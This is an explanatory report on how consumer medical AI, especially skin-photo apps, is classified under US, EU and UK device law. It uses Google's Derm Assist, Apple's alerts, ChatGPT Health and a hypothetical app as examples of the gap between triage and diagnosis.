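# Intended use for consumer medical AI: setting limits between triage and diagnosis

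## What an intended-use statement fixes, and why skin apps test it

Consumer medical AI is software that takes a person's photos, measurements or typed answers and returns health information to that person without a clinician in between. Skin is a common subject because a phone camera can record much of what a doctor would look at first. Medical device law starts from what the maker intends the product to do, for whom and in what setting. Regulators call this the intended use in the US and the intended purpose in the EU and the UK.

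The maker sets out a device's intended use in a short statement, but regulators don't rely on that statement alone. Under *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), guidance from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the intended purpose depends on how an objective observer would read the labels, instructions, advertising and technical file together. An advert that promises to spot skin cancer therefore counts towards an app's intended purpose even if the small print denies it. Within the intended use, the indications for use name the conditions and patients for which the maker offers the device. As a rule of thumb, the MHRA suggests that if no clinical trial could show that the product does what the statement claims, the statement is probably a bad one.

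The example app is a hypothetical phone app that photographs a spot or rash, asks a few questions and returns advice. Its maker has not decided what form that advice will take. Most of its training photos show light skin, and anyone with a phone can download it.

### The parts of the statement

*Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the IMDRF, a forum where national regulators draft common guidance, includes a fill-in template for an intended-use statement. It has blanks for the medical purpose, the condition, the patients, the users, the setting, the exclusions, the inputs, the outputs and how the output feeds into the final healthcare decision. For an app that a patient uses alone, seven parts matter most: user, population, input, conditions covered, output, action and exclusions.

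The instructions for two current skin products show how makers fill in intended-use statements. SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026) covers a consumer app that rates single spots for cancer risk. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026) covers DERM, a tool that both clinicians and patients use, sometimes with a dermoscope (a magnifying lens that clips onto a phone).

| Part | SkinVision | Skin Analytics (DERM) |
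|---|---|---|
| User | Laypeople, on their own phones | Patients checking themselves; separately, clinicians |
| Population | Adults | Adults with a spot that raises suspicion of skin cancer |
| Input | A phone photo, plus any symptoms the user ticks | Phone photos, dermoscope images or both |
| Conditions covered | The three most common skin cancers | Those three cancers, some precancerous and atypical lesions, and common benign ones |
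| Output | High or low risk | A suspected diagnosis, a referral recommendation or both |
| Action | See a doctor, preferably within four weeks, or keep monitoring | No appointment, a routine one, or an urgent one, ideally within one to two weeks |
| Exclusions | Among others: darker skin types, rashes, spots under a nail | Among others: rashes, bleeding spots, palms and soles, spots under a nail |

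The intended user is an important part of an intended-use statement. The IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. A dermatologist can weigh a result from DERM against the patient's history and an examination, but a lay user, someone without clinical training who uses the tool on their own or a relative's problem, usually has only the result. The user and the patient can also be different people, as when a parent photographs a child's rash, so a statement that names only one of them is incomplete. Skin Analytics addresses this by ruling out photos of anyone else's skin.

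When a maker does not fully specify the intended population, the MHRA assumes the largest one possible and expects evidence of safety and effectiveness across all of it. If the example app's maker wrote only that the app "helps people understand skin problems", a regulator could take that to cover every age, skin tone and skin disease.

The MHRA gives the example of software intended to help family doctors find gall bladder cancer in adults aged 18 to 70. Reviewers discover that the data came from a single specialist centre, that more than 80% of the patients were women, and that the patients were aged 43 to 79. The maker has to test the software with family doctors and change the stated age range to 45 to 75, and the software reaches the market two years late. These changes address the patients' ages and the intended users, but not the shortage of men in the data, which is the same kind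 of problem.

Skin apps strain the format most in their exclusions. SkinVision gives its indication for use as "a picture of a lesion on human skin". Further down, in its list of contraindications, it advises against using the app on skin types IV, V and VI, citing camera limitations. These are the darker half of the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it burns and tans. The IMDRF allows a long list of contraindications to appear elsewhere in the labelling, but a user who reads only the indication will get the wrong idea about whom the app is for. Skin Analytics puts its warning inside the intended-use section itself, stating that it has evaluated DERM mainly on types I to IV and advising caution on the rest. This is weaker than an exclusion, and it leaves a person with type VI skin to decide how to use a phone app cautiously.

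### Triage, diagnosis and the outputs between them

Triage means deciding how soon and where someone should get care, without naming the disease. Diagnosis means concluding which disease the person has. The two are closer than makers sometimes imply. The IMDRF lists triage as a diagnostic purpose, alongside screening and primary diagnosis, and places it early in the course of care. Triage does come early in a clinic, where a nurse sorts patients and passes them on to someone else. But when an app reassures a user and advises home care, triage is the last step unless the spot changes or the user starts to worry again.

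Undertriage is advice that is less urgent than clinicians would judge right, and overtriage is advice that is more urgent. Both can result from several kinds of output, which can be ranked by how much the maker claims about a particular spot. Suppose a woman uses the example app to photograph a dark, changing mark on her calf, and the mark is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

An intended use of providing general information commits the maker to almost nothing. The app shows a user articles about moles, or pictures that resemble hers, and she draws the conclusion. If she decides that her mole matches a picture of a harmless one, she may do nothing for months, yet it would be hard to find a false statement in the app.

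A condition list names several conditions that might match her photos and answers. It fails if melanoma is missing, and it can fail even if melanoma is listed, because she has to choose among the entries and the benign ones are more comforting. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a Google survey experiment in which participants imagined that other people's skin cases were their own. Those with an AI condition list named the condition correctly 23% of the time, against 8% for those using ordinary searches. However, their choice of next step did not improve significantly, and it was less urgent than dermatologists advised slightly more often (30% against 27%).

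Urgency advice gives the next step without naming a disease: home care, a routine appointment, an urgent one or the emergency department. It is the easiest output to act on, so its errors can lead directly to the wrong care. Undertriage delays the woman's treatment. Overtriage sends someone with a harmless mark to a clinic, which costs money, causes worry and takes an appointment that another patient needed. Because the app names no disease, neither of them can look one up to check the advice.

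A cancer risk flag indicates only whether a spot looks more or less likely to be cancer. A wrong flag gives users who have cancer a reason to stop worrying, or frightens users who are well. Lay users may also take "low risk" to mean "nothing wrong", though the flag covers only the cancers on the maker's list. SkinVision partly guards against this by following up with users who receive a low-risk result but report itching, bleeding, change or infection.

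A named diagnosis is the strongest claim. If the app tells the woman that she has a harmless growth, she has an explanation as well as reassurance, and she may repeat it to her doctor. The wrong name for a rash can also lead to the wrong treatment. For example, a steroid cream bought for eczema can make a fungal infection worse. Skin Analytics stops just short of naming a diagnosis. It uses wording such as "features consistent with" a particular benign growth, and adds that DERM does not give a definitive diagnosis.

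Harm does not rise evenly along this sequence, because wrongly telling someone to stay at home can be fatal, while mistaking one harmless growth for another matters little. Some products also combine outputs. DERM, for example, gives both a suspected diagnosis and a referral recommendation, and each needs its own evidence.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It is lower when prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease, is lower. SkinVision reports a sensitivity above 90% for the three common cancers and a specificity of 89% among its users. A person with a high-risk result wants to know how likely they are to have cancer, and neither figure gives that probability.

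### Google's Derm Assist

In May 2021 Google previewed a web app, Derm Assist, that raised nearly all of these difficulties. Google's *Using AI to help find answers to common skin conditions* describes how the user took three photos of a skin, hair or nail problem from different angles and answered questions about skin type, duration and symptoms. The app drew on 288 conditions and returned a list of possible matches, each with information that dermatologists had reviewed. Google wrote that the tool was "not intended to provide a diagnosis". The app had the CE mark required for sale in the EU. It was marked as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, under rules that let makers certify such products themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not evaluated it.

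The app's stated output was a list of conditions, but it would also flag potentially serious ones such as melanoma, according to MedCity News. Google's claims about the app also conflicted. A press report that the law firm Epstein Becker Green republished in 2021 describes an on-screen warning that the suggestions "aren't a medical diagnosis" and says a spokesperson likened the app to a search engine. Yet Google's announcement said its AI was "on par with" board-certified dermatologists in accuracy. Bradley Thompson, a lawyer at the firm, thought that comparison might interest the FDA. He had a point, because advertising an app as matching dermatologists invites people to rely on it as they would on a dermatologist rather than a search engine.

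The sharper criticism was about the population studied. Google's announcement promised a model for "all skin types". Vice's *Google's New Dermatology App Wasn't Designed for People With Darker Skin* reported that the *Nature Medicine* study behind the app used 64,837 images of 12,399 patients in two states, with about 3.5% from people with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI (brown or black skin). Ade Adamson, a dermatologist at the University of Texas, told Vice that Google should have published a prospective study of bias and accuracy first. He also said it was naive to expect users not to take the app's suggestions as diagnoses, or as evidence that nothing was wrong.

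Google replied that it had kept developing the model since that study, using data donated by thousands of people and millions more curated images. It also shared slides showing 87.9% accuracy for Black patients, the highest of any ethnic group. But Google had grouped patients by ethnicity, not by skin type, and the study behind the slides included nobody with type VI skin. The newer data may well have been better, but the public could not check. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, count 46 type VI samples among the 16,530 that Google used for training in the published work, and one among the 4,146 it used for validation, spread over 26 conditions. For many of those conditions, the model therefore had no training examples on the darkest skin. They also note that the app never went through a prospective trial and that no public data exist on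 how it performed in use.

Vandersluis and Savulescu write that Google released Derm Assist in Europe in 2021, but Tech Brew's *Google wants to help you ID that weird rash with AI* (2023) describes the app as still in testing. Both could be true if Google ran a small pilot that never grew into a full launch. Google's undated page *Transforming healthcare with AI* describes the app as "no longer in development" and doesn't give a reason.

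Since June 2023, Google's visual search tool, Lens, has accepted photos of skin and returned similar-looking images from the web. This commits Google to less than a list of conditions would. Google describes the results as "informational only" and the feature as unrelated to Derm Assist. Research prototypes, such as the one that Sayres and Liu tested, still list conditions.

### How many people ask

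Many people already use AI for health questions, even where its makers have not settled what it is for. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, cites a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the previous year. In a separate KFF survey, 29% said they used AI chatbots for health information at least monthly. Neither figure is specific to questions about skin. Some people also ask chatbots about photos. Tanatarova quotes a dentist, Andrew Elnazir, who sees patients worried that they need a lot of dental work because of what a chatbot told them about a picture of their teeth.

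## How US law classifies the example app

Before selling the example app in the US, its maker needs to know whether the app is a medical device, whether the FDA enforces its rules against devices of that kind, and which route to market applies. These depend on the output the maker chooses and on whether the app analyses the photo or only the user's typed answers.

### Whether the app is a device

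In US law a device is an article intended for diagnosing, curing, treating, mitigating or preventing disease, and software can be one. *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it.

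Statements include labels, advertising and what sales staff tell customers. The FDA added product design to the regulation's text in 2021. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, lists other evidence that could bear on intent, including internal company documents, claims a company never made public, and a product's "well-known uses and abuses."

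Suppose the example app's maker trains its model on photos that dermatologists have labelled as melanoma or benign, and buys search ads on the phrase "is my mole cancer". The app's terms of service say that it does not diagnose anything. The FDA would weigh that disclaimer against the training labels, the ads and the way the app sorts each new photo, and most of this evidence would suggest that the app is intended for diagnosis. A disclaimer can support a maker's account of what a product is for, but it isn't enough when the design and advertising contradict that account.

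It is less clear how much weight the FDA can give to a maker's knowledge of how customers use its product. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) recounts how the FDA kept a provision on such knowledge in a 2017 version of the rule, then rewrote it after fierce objections. Under the final text, a device does not acquire a new intended use solely because its maker knows that health care providers use it that way. But this protection covers only devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review, and only use by professionals, so it does not protect the maker of an unauthorised app who knows that laypeople check their moles with it.

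The FDA's 2025 dispute with WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, shows how little a disclaimer can achieve. WHOOP sold a feature that estimated blood pressure and described it as a wellness tool. In a warning letter that July, the FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is inherently tied to diagnosing high blood pressure, whatever the company called it. The agency has since relaxed its policy on such estimates by revising its guidance on wellness products, but its view of disclaimers did not change.

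### The decision-support exclusion

Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device in 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the exclusions: administrative software, software that supports a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, tools that store or display certain data, and some clinical decision support software.

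Makers of diagnostic software most want the last of these, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device. It must display or analyse medical information, make its recommendations to a health care professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them rather than rely mainly on the software.

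The example app fails several of the criteria for exclusion from the device definition. It analyses an image, and the FDA's guidance counts a photo as a medical image if someone takes or analyses it for a medical purpose. Its recommendations go to a patient, who usually can't check the reasoning because a list of visual features means little to someone who has never learned to read them. Any one of these failures is enough to make the app a device, so it would still be one if the maker sold the same photo analysis to family doctors.

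### Devices the FDA chooses not to pursue

The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices, a practice called enforcement discretion. These products are still legally devices, and the agency can start enforcing the requirements by revising a guidance document.

The FDA's policy on mobile medical apps matters most here. The September 2022 version lists functions the agency does not intend to pursue, including software that takes a checklist of common signs and symptoms and returns possible conditions with advice on when to see a clinician. Another entry covers questionnaires that recommend the type of health care facility a person needs. These entries cover a condition list and a simple form of urgency advice, so a version of the example app that only asked questions would have a good case for falling under both.

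Neither entry mentions analysing a photo. The policy is lenient when a patient uses a camera to show a clinician a skin lesion, because the clinician interprets the image. But it lists software that analyses an individual's data to produce a patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation among the functions the FDA regulates. Oddly, the policy therefore treats an app that relies on a worried person's description of a rash more leniently than one that analyses a photo of it, even if the photo app is more accurate.

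In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidances on general wellness products and clinical decision support, changes the Congressional Research Service calls "somewhat deregulatory". The wellness guidance covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. It now leaves more room for wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, if the maker offers them for wellness and makes no medical claims. A sunscreen reminder app could qualify, but an app that checks a mole for melanoma could not, because its purpose is to find a disease.

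The revised decision-support guidance is more relaxed about software that gives a clinician one recommendation, where it previously expected several options. This does not help the example app because, under the guidance, it still matters whether a health care professional can independently review the basis for the advice, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) recommends that companies start by considering realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their own claims.

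### The route to market

If the FDA regulates the app as a device, the app's class determines how much the maker must show. Class I is low risk, class II moderate and class III high. In all three, the maker has general duties such as registering the product and reporting injuries. Most AI devices are in class II and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A novel product of low or moderate risk can instead go through De Novo classification, which creates a new category that later products can use as a predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

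The example app has no obvious predicate. The nearest skin device, DermaSensor, is a handheld scanner for doctors that the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2024, and moving from a doctor to a lay user changes the intended use. The developer would therefore probably use De Novo and aim for class II. If the FDA decided that special requirements for that type of device could not control the risks of home use, the app would stay in class III.

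The maker also has to choose between prescription and over-the-counter sale. An over-the-counter device must carry directions that a layperson can follow to use it safely for its intended purpose. A device that cannot meet this requirement is available only through a licensed practitioner. A dermatologist could prescribe the example app to patients who need to watch particular moles between visits, and would then know who was using it, on which moles, and on what type of skin. If anyone could download the app, the maker would have to show that unsupervised users understand the result.

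### Apple's notifications

Two FDA-authorised over-the-counter alerts from Apple stop short of a diagnosis and are useful models for a cancer risk flag. The first, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018, uses the Apple Watch's pulse sensor to look for irregular rhythms that suggest atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. The second, which the FDA cleared in September 2025, looks for patterns that suggest high blood pressure. Both are class II devices.

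Apple's indications for use are similar for both features. Each alert tells the user that the watch has detected signs that suggest a condition. Neither feature replaces traditional diagnosis, and a user who gets no alert may still have the condition. Neither is for people under 22. The rhythm feature also excludes anyone already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, and the blood pressure feature excludes pregnant users and anyone who already knows they have high blood pressure.

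In Apple's validation study, the blood pressure feature correctly alerted about 41% of people with high blood pressure and wrongly alerted about 8% of those without it. The 41% sensitivity is easier to accept because the feature sends no message to everyone else, whereas it would be alarming in a test that told them they were fine. Wearers may still be reassured when they get no alert.

WHOOP used its disclaimer to argue that its feature was not a device. Apple accepted that its features were devices, submitted evidence, and agreed with the FDA on wording that limits what the alerts mean. Apple's "not a diagnosis" wording is therefore part of an indication that the FDA has reviewed along with the test results.

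The example app could copy this only in part. Someone who photographs a mole expects an answer, so the app can't stay silent as a watch can. It could say "see a doctor about this" for some spots and "this app can't rule out cancer" for the rest, which comes closest to Apple's design. A "low risk" result like SkinVision's is a second claim, and the Apple precedents don't support it. Apple's exclusions also rely on facts that users know about themselves, such as their age or an earlier diagnosis, whereas an exclusion based on skin tone would require users to classify themselves on a scale that most have never seen.

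### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It covers devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to open-ended input, as chatbots do. A classifier that sorts photos into fixed categories is outside its scope, but the example app would be covered if a language model interpreted the photo or wrote the advice. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses.

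The paper's main idea is a grid. One axis is what the software does, and the other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels for the first axis: giving information without directing the user, directing an action, taking an action under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the paper's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high, even though the software only gives information.

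Hall Render reports that an output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even if the software avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. For a chatbot, the FDA would look at how a realistic conversation develops, since one that starts with general information can end in instructions.

The paper also raises the possibility that patient-facing functions carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients are less able to judge whether an output is reliable. For tools that tell people whether to seek care, the FDA is considering both undertriage and overtriage, and notes that overtriage can reduce trust over time. An app that sent every user to a dermatologist would therefore not automatically count as safe.

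This grid changes the order of the example app's outputs. Urgency advice such as "see a doctor this week" ranks higher on the first axis than a named diagnosis such as "this looks like eczema", because it tells the user more about what to do, even though it names no disease. A maker who replaces diagnosis with triage therefore makes a weaker medical claim but a more directive one.

The FDA is considering an approach to evidence that resembles how medicine assesses doctors. The maker would first run the finished product through standard tests of safety, knowledge and reliability, including how well it performs across demographic groups, accents and levels of literacy. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, such as past patient cases, actors playing patients, or a clinical trial. Not every device would need a trial. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty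 before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would be tempting but risky for an app with thin data on darker skin, because the people missing from the tests would be exposed to any errors while the maker gathered the evidence. Monitoring might not find those errors either, because a maker seldom learns that a user it reassured later had a melanoma removed elsewhere.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supports a grid of this kind but objects to several features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes these points:

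- Makers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on either axis. The Chamber agrees that "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, but says that the FDA should also explain what does, with worked examples.
- Sharp lines between the boxes would give makers a reason to design around the lines instead of reducing risk.
- The grid should guide risk management and evidence, and should not become a second classification system alongside classes I to III.
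- The FDA should not presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it.

The example app shows why the first objection is a good one. "Possible melanoma", "high risk" and "see a doctor within two weeks" might all lead to the same appointment, and the grid doesn't make clear whether they belong at the same level. The objection about patients is less persuasive here. The Chamber contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future clinic visit with one that recommends an immediate change in medication, and argues that the path from output to clinical action is what matters. But someone whom the example app reassures may never make an appointment, so there may be no clinician on that path.

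Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies two larger gaps. The FDA's paper does not address whether a given function is a device, and it does not explain how the grid relates to the three existing classes. The law firm expects that formal policy could be months or years away. The public had filed more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them. According to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026), provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. A consumer app has no provider to share that responsibility.

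### Whether ChatGPT Health is a device

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, ask about test results and prepare for appointments. The announcement describes it as support for medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". It is the largest case of the US intended-use question, and the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence of intent.

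*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a post by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile for the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's health law centre, argues that the example app is a device. The intent rule is broad, so the FDA may consider how customers actually use a product and how the company designed and distributes it. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish, and OpenAI acknowledges that users already ask its original chatbot about health. Martin and Peile argue that if the company knows this and builds no barrier against it, the missing barrier is a feature of the design, and the intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. One function with a medical purpose is enough, even if the rest of the product only supports a healthy lifestyle.

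The weak step in the argument is inferring intention from a missing barrier. A firm can fail to prevent a use without wanting it, and by the same reasoning an ordinary search engine would be a medical device. But ChatGPT Health differs from a search engine in ways that support the argument. It has "health" in its name, and it takes in medical records to give answers about one person. The FDA can use this evidence from design and marketing without settling how much a company's knowledge of a use counts toward intent.

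Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* argues the opposite. The article is about mental health chatbots and was written after an FDA advisory committee discussed them in November 2025 but before ChatGPT Health existed. It argues that these chatbots offer general coping skills, do not claim to treat any condition, and do not assess users or tailor medical interventions to them. It also argues that regulation would add costs, starting with an annual registration fee of $11,423, and would make cheap support harder to get while therapists are scarce.

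The point about cost is a fair reason for the FDA to be lenient with a product, but it does not affect whether the product is a device. The legal argument depends on the product giving general advice and making modest claims, so it does not apply well to one that reads a user's own records. The article also weakens its case by citing a trial in which a chatbot cut depressive symptoms by 51%, because a maker that advertised that result would be claiming to treat depression.

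In practice the FDA has not regulated these products. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview, and Martin and Peile criticize this. Their reading of the written rule is the stronger one, at least for questions about a user's own symptoms, but a rule that the FDA does not apply gives a maker little guidance. A small company selling a skin app would be unwise to expect the same treatment, because its product has a single, medical purpose, while a general chatbot has thousands. Even if the FDA never acts, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue misleading health claims.

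### Whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI device

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that on June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance of what it describes as the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. A government spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and that none was generative.

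The FDA cleared UpDoc through a 510(k) on December 23, 2025. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc is a prescription app that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions for taking insulin. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose, the blood sugar target and the rules for adjusting the dose, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. Patients can report their blood sugar readings by voice or chat. The FDA's clearance papers (2025) add that UpDoc doesn't interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company ran no clinical trial, and neither document mentions a language model.

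Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) interprets the records as describing a fixed dosing protocol with a conversational interface. In June the firm was unsure whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a later one, but by August it was citing the December clearance as an example of a language model cleared through a 510(k). The FDA's definition helps reconcile the accounts. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency counts a device as generative when generative AI is integral to its output or functionality, and UpDoc's medical output comes from a calculation.

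The FDA has probably cleared a device containing a language model, according to its maker, but probably has not authorised any device whose medical advice comes from one. The closest candidate for patients is an application from RecovryAI, which received the FDA's breakthrough designation in March 2026. That status brings faster and closer contact with reviewers but does not permit sale. The example app could follow UpDoc by letting a chatbot collect the history while a tested classifier and fixed rules decide the result. Unlike UpDoc, though, it would have no clinician setting its limits, and its users would not already have a diagnosis.

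### The example app, output by output

The table gives the most likely classification for each output, first for a version of the app that uses only the person's typed answers and then for one that analyses the photo. Only the FDA can settle the classification of a particular product, and a maker can ask the agency about it before submitting anything.

| Output | Typed answers only | Photo analysis |
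|---|---|---|
| General information | Probably not a device | Arguably a device if the app picks material to match the user's spot |
| Condition list | Device, probably under enforcement discretion | Device; probably class II through De Novo |
| Urgency advice | Device, probably under enforcement discretion if it suggests a type of care | Device; De Novo, with evidence on errors in both directions |
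| Cancer risk flag | Device, with a weaker case for discretion | Device; De Novo, on the model of Apple's alerts |
| Named diagnosis | Device that the FDA regulates | Device; De Novo at best, and possibly class III |

Providing general information is the safest choice only if the user does the matching herself. Once the app compares her photo with its library and shows the closest pictures, it is analysing an image for a medical purpose, even if it doesn't name a condition. Google Lens does something similar, but it is a search tool for every kind of object, while the example app has only a medical purpose.

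A condition list based on a photo is the hardest to classify. The photo probably takes the app outside the entry in the mobile-app policy, because the software now interprets an image of one person's skin. The maker could still argue that the app is a symptom checker with an extra input. Google never tested this question in the US with Derm Assist.

Software that gives urgency advice from a photo is a device for the same reason, and its maker would need to show how often it tells people with a serious condition that they don't need an appointment. Leaving out the name of a disease helps the maker very little, because the woman with a melanoma on her calf suffers the same delay whether the app tells her "harmless growth" or "no appointment needed".

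The FDA could hold a cancer risk flag to the kind of standard it applied to Apple if the flag is limited to advising users to see a doctor, with no claim about the remaining spots. If the app also labeled spots "low risk," the maker would have to show how many cancers fall into that group, in lay users' own photos and across the skin tones of people who will use the app. To name a diagnosis, the maker would need the same evidence for every disease on its list, including rare ones for which it may have only a handful of photos.

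## How EU and UK law classify the example app

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since 26 May 2021. Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which carried an older EU directive into British law, according to MedDeviceGuide's *UK Medical Device Regulation Post-Brexit*. Both systems sort devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The maker of ordinary class I software can declare for itself that the product complies. From class IIa upwards, an independent auditor, called a notified body in the EU and an approved body in Great Britain, must check the maker's work first.

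### Which documents set the intended purpose

Under the MDR, the intended purpose is the use the maker states for the device on the label, in the instructions, in any promotional or sales material, and in the clinical evaluation, where the maker assesses the clinical evidence. Unlike the American definition, it doesn't include the product's design or distribution.

The main guidance on software is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), usually cited as MDCG 2019-11. The group consists of representatives of all the member states. The current version dates from June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The guidance is not binding, but notified bodies work from it.

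Under the guidance, software is a medical device if it does more with data than store, send or simply search it, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose. The example app meets all three conditions once it analyses a user's photo. A medical atlas does not meet the second condition, so an app that showed everyone the same articles would stay outside the MDR. The risk of harm is not considered at this stage, and the EU has no general counterpart to the FDA's policy of not enforcing its requirements for some low-risk devices.

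Article 7 of the MDR also covers claims. The maker may not make a claim about the medical purpose, or put a CE mark on the software, without clinical evidence for that claim. If the example app's adverts promise results "for all skin tones", the maker needs evidence for that promise just as it does for "finds melanoma".

### When the app does more than its statement

Suppose the maker calls the example app a photo diary and adds a chat window to help users take sharper pictures, but the language model behind it starts answering the question "Is this cancer?"

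Specialists disagree about how much this unstated behaviour counts in the EU. *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, by the Austrian law firm DORDA, argues that a chatbot that analyses symptoms or performs triage is a medical device however its maker markets it. *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), by the compliance software company OpenRegulatory, argues that whether software is a medical device depends almost entirely on what the maker claims, not on how the software works. The MDR's definition is closer to OpenRegulatory's reading because it rests on the maker's own documents. The two readings differ less in practice because, under the guidance, the intended purpose should cover every function that serves a medical purpose. A maker who learns what the chat window is doing therefore has to either declare it or stop it.

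The MHRA calls the gradual version of this problem function creep. A maker keeps adding features until the intended purpose is vague and no longer matches the evidence. Software that began outside medical device law can come under it this way.

In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on the subject with companies, clinicians, researchers and patient representatives. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not agency policy. Delegates thought that software's actual function and risks should decide how it is classified, and that a disclaimer or the maker's stated intent was not enough if the software gave people definite new medical information. They felt that Numan's AI health coach, currently a wellness tool, would come close to being a medical device once it interpreted a user's own blood results. A photo of the user's own mole is as personal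 as those results.

Delegates preferred technical guardrails to disclaimers, but noted that if a regulated app refuses too many questions, its users may go to a general chatbot that refuses fewer. For the example app, this is still the better risk to take, because the maker can test a chat window that handles only photo quality but not one that answers any question.

### Rule 11, step by step

The MDR's classification rule for software is Rule 11. It works as follows:

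1. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. The Coordination Group reads this broadly enough to cover almost all medical software.
2. The maker then considers what could happen if someone acted on wrong information. If the decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III. If it could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery, the software is in class IIb. The guidance counts harms that are reasonably likely.
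3. Software that only monitors the body is in class IIa, or class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
4. All other software is in class I.

If several parts of the rule fit, the strictest one applies.

If the example app wrongly tells the woman with a melanoma on her calf that the mark is low risk, she may wait while the cancer spreads, and it could kill her. On a plain reading, that puts the app in class III. The guidance includes a close parallel, software that analyses images from a near-infrared scanner to detect melanoma. It puts the scanner alone in class IIa but the software in class III, because the software's purpose is cancer diagnosis. RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* also quotes this passage.

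The guidance also includes an illustrative table, adapted from the IMDRF's risk scheme, that combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with the significance of the software's information.

| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
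| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software that reads scans to guide stroke treatment is in class III. An app that detects abnormal heartbeats and alerts a doctor is in class IIb. Software that scores depression from symptoms a patient enters is also in class IIb, so a product can reach that class without analysing images. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa because it only informs care, even though the guidance treats cancer as a critical disease.

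The chemotherapy example is a poor basis for a maker's claim that a skin app merely "informs" its users. In that example, a doctor who knows the patient chooses the drug, whereas the woman with the melanoma decides alone whether to book an appointment. The table is also only an aid, and Rule 11 prevails if the table gives a lower class.

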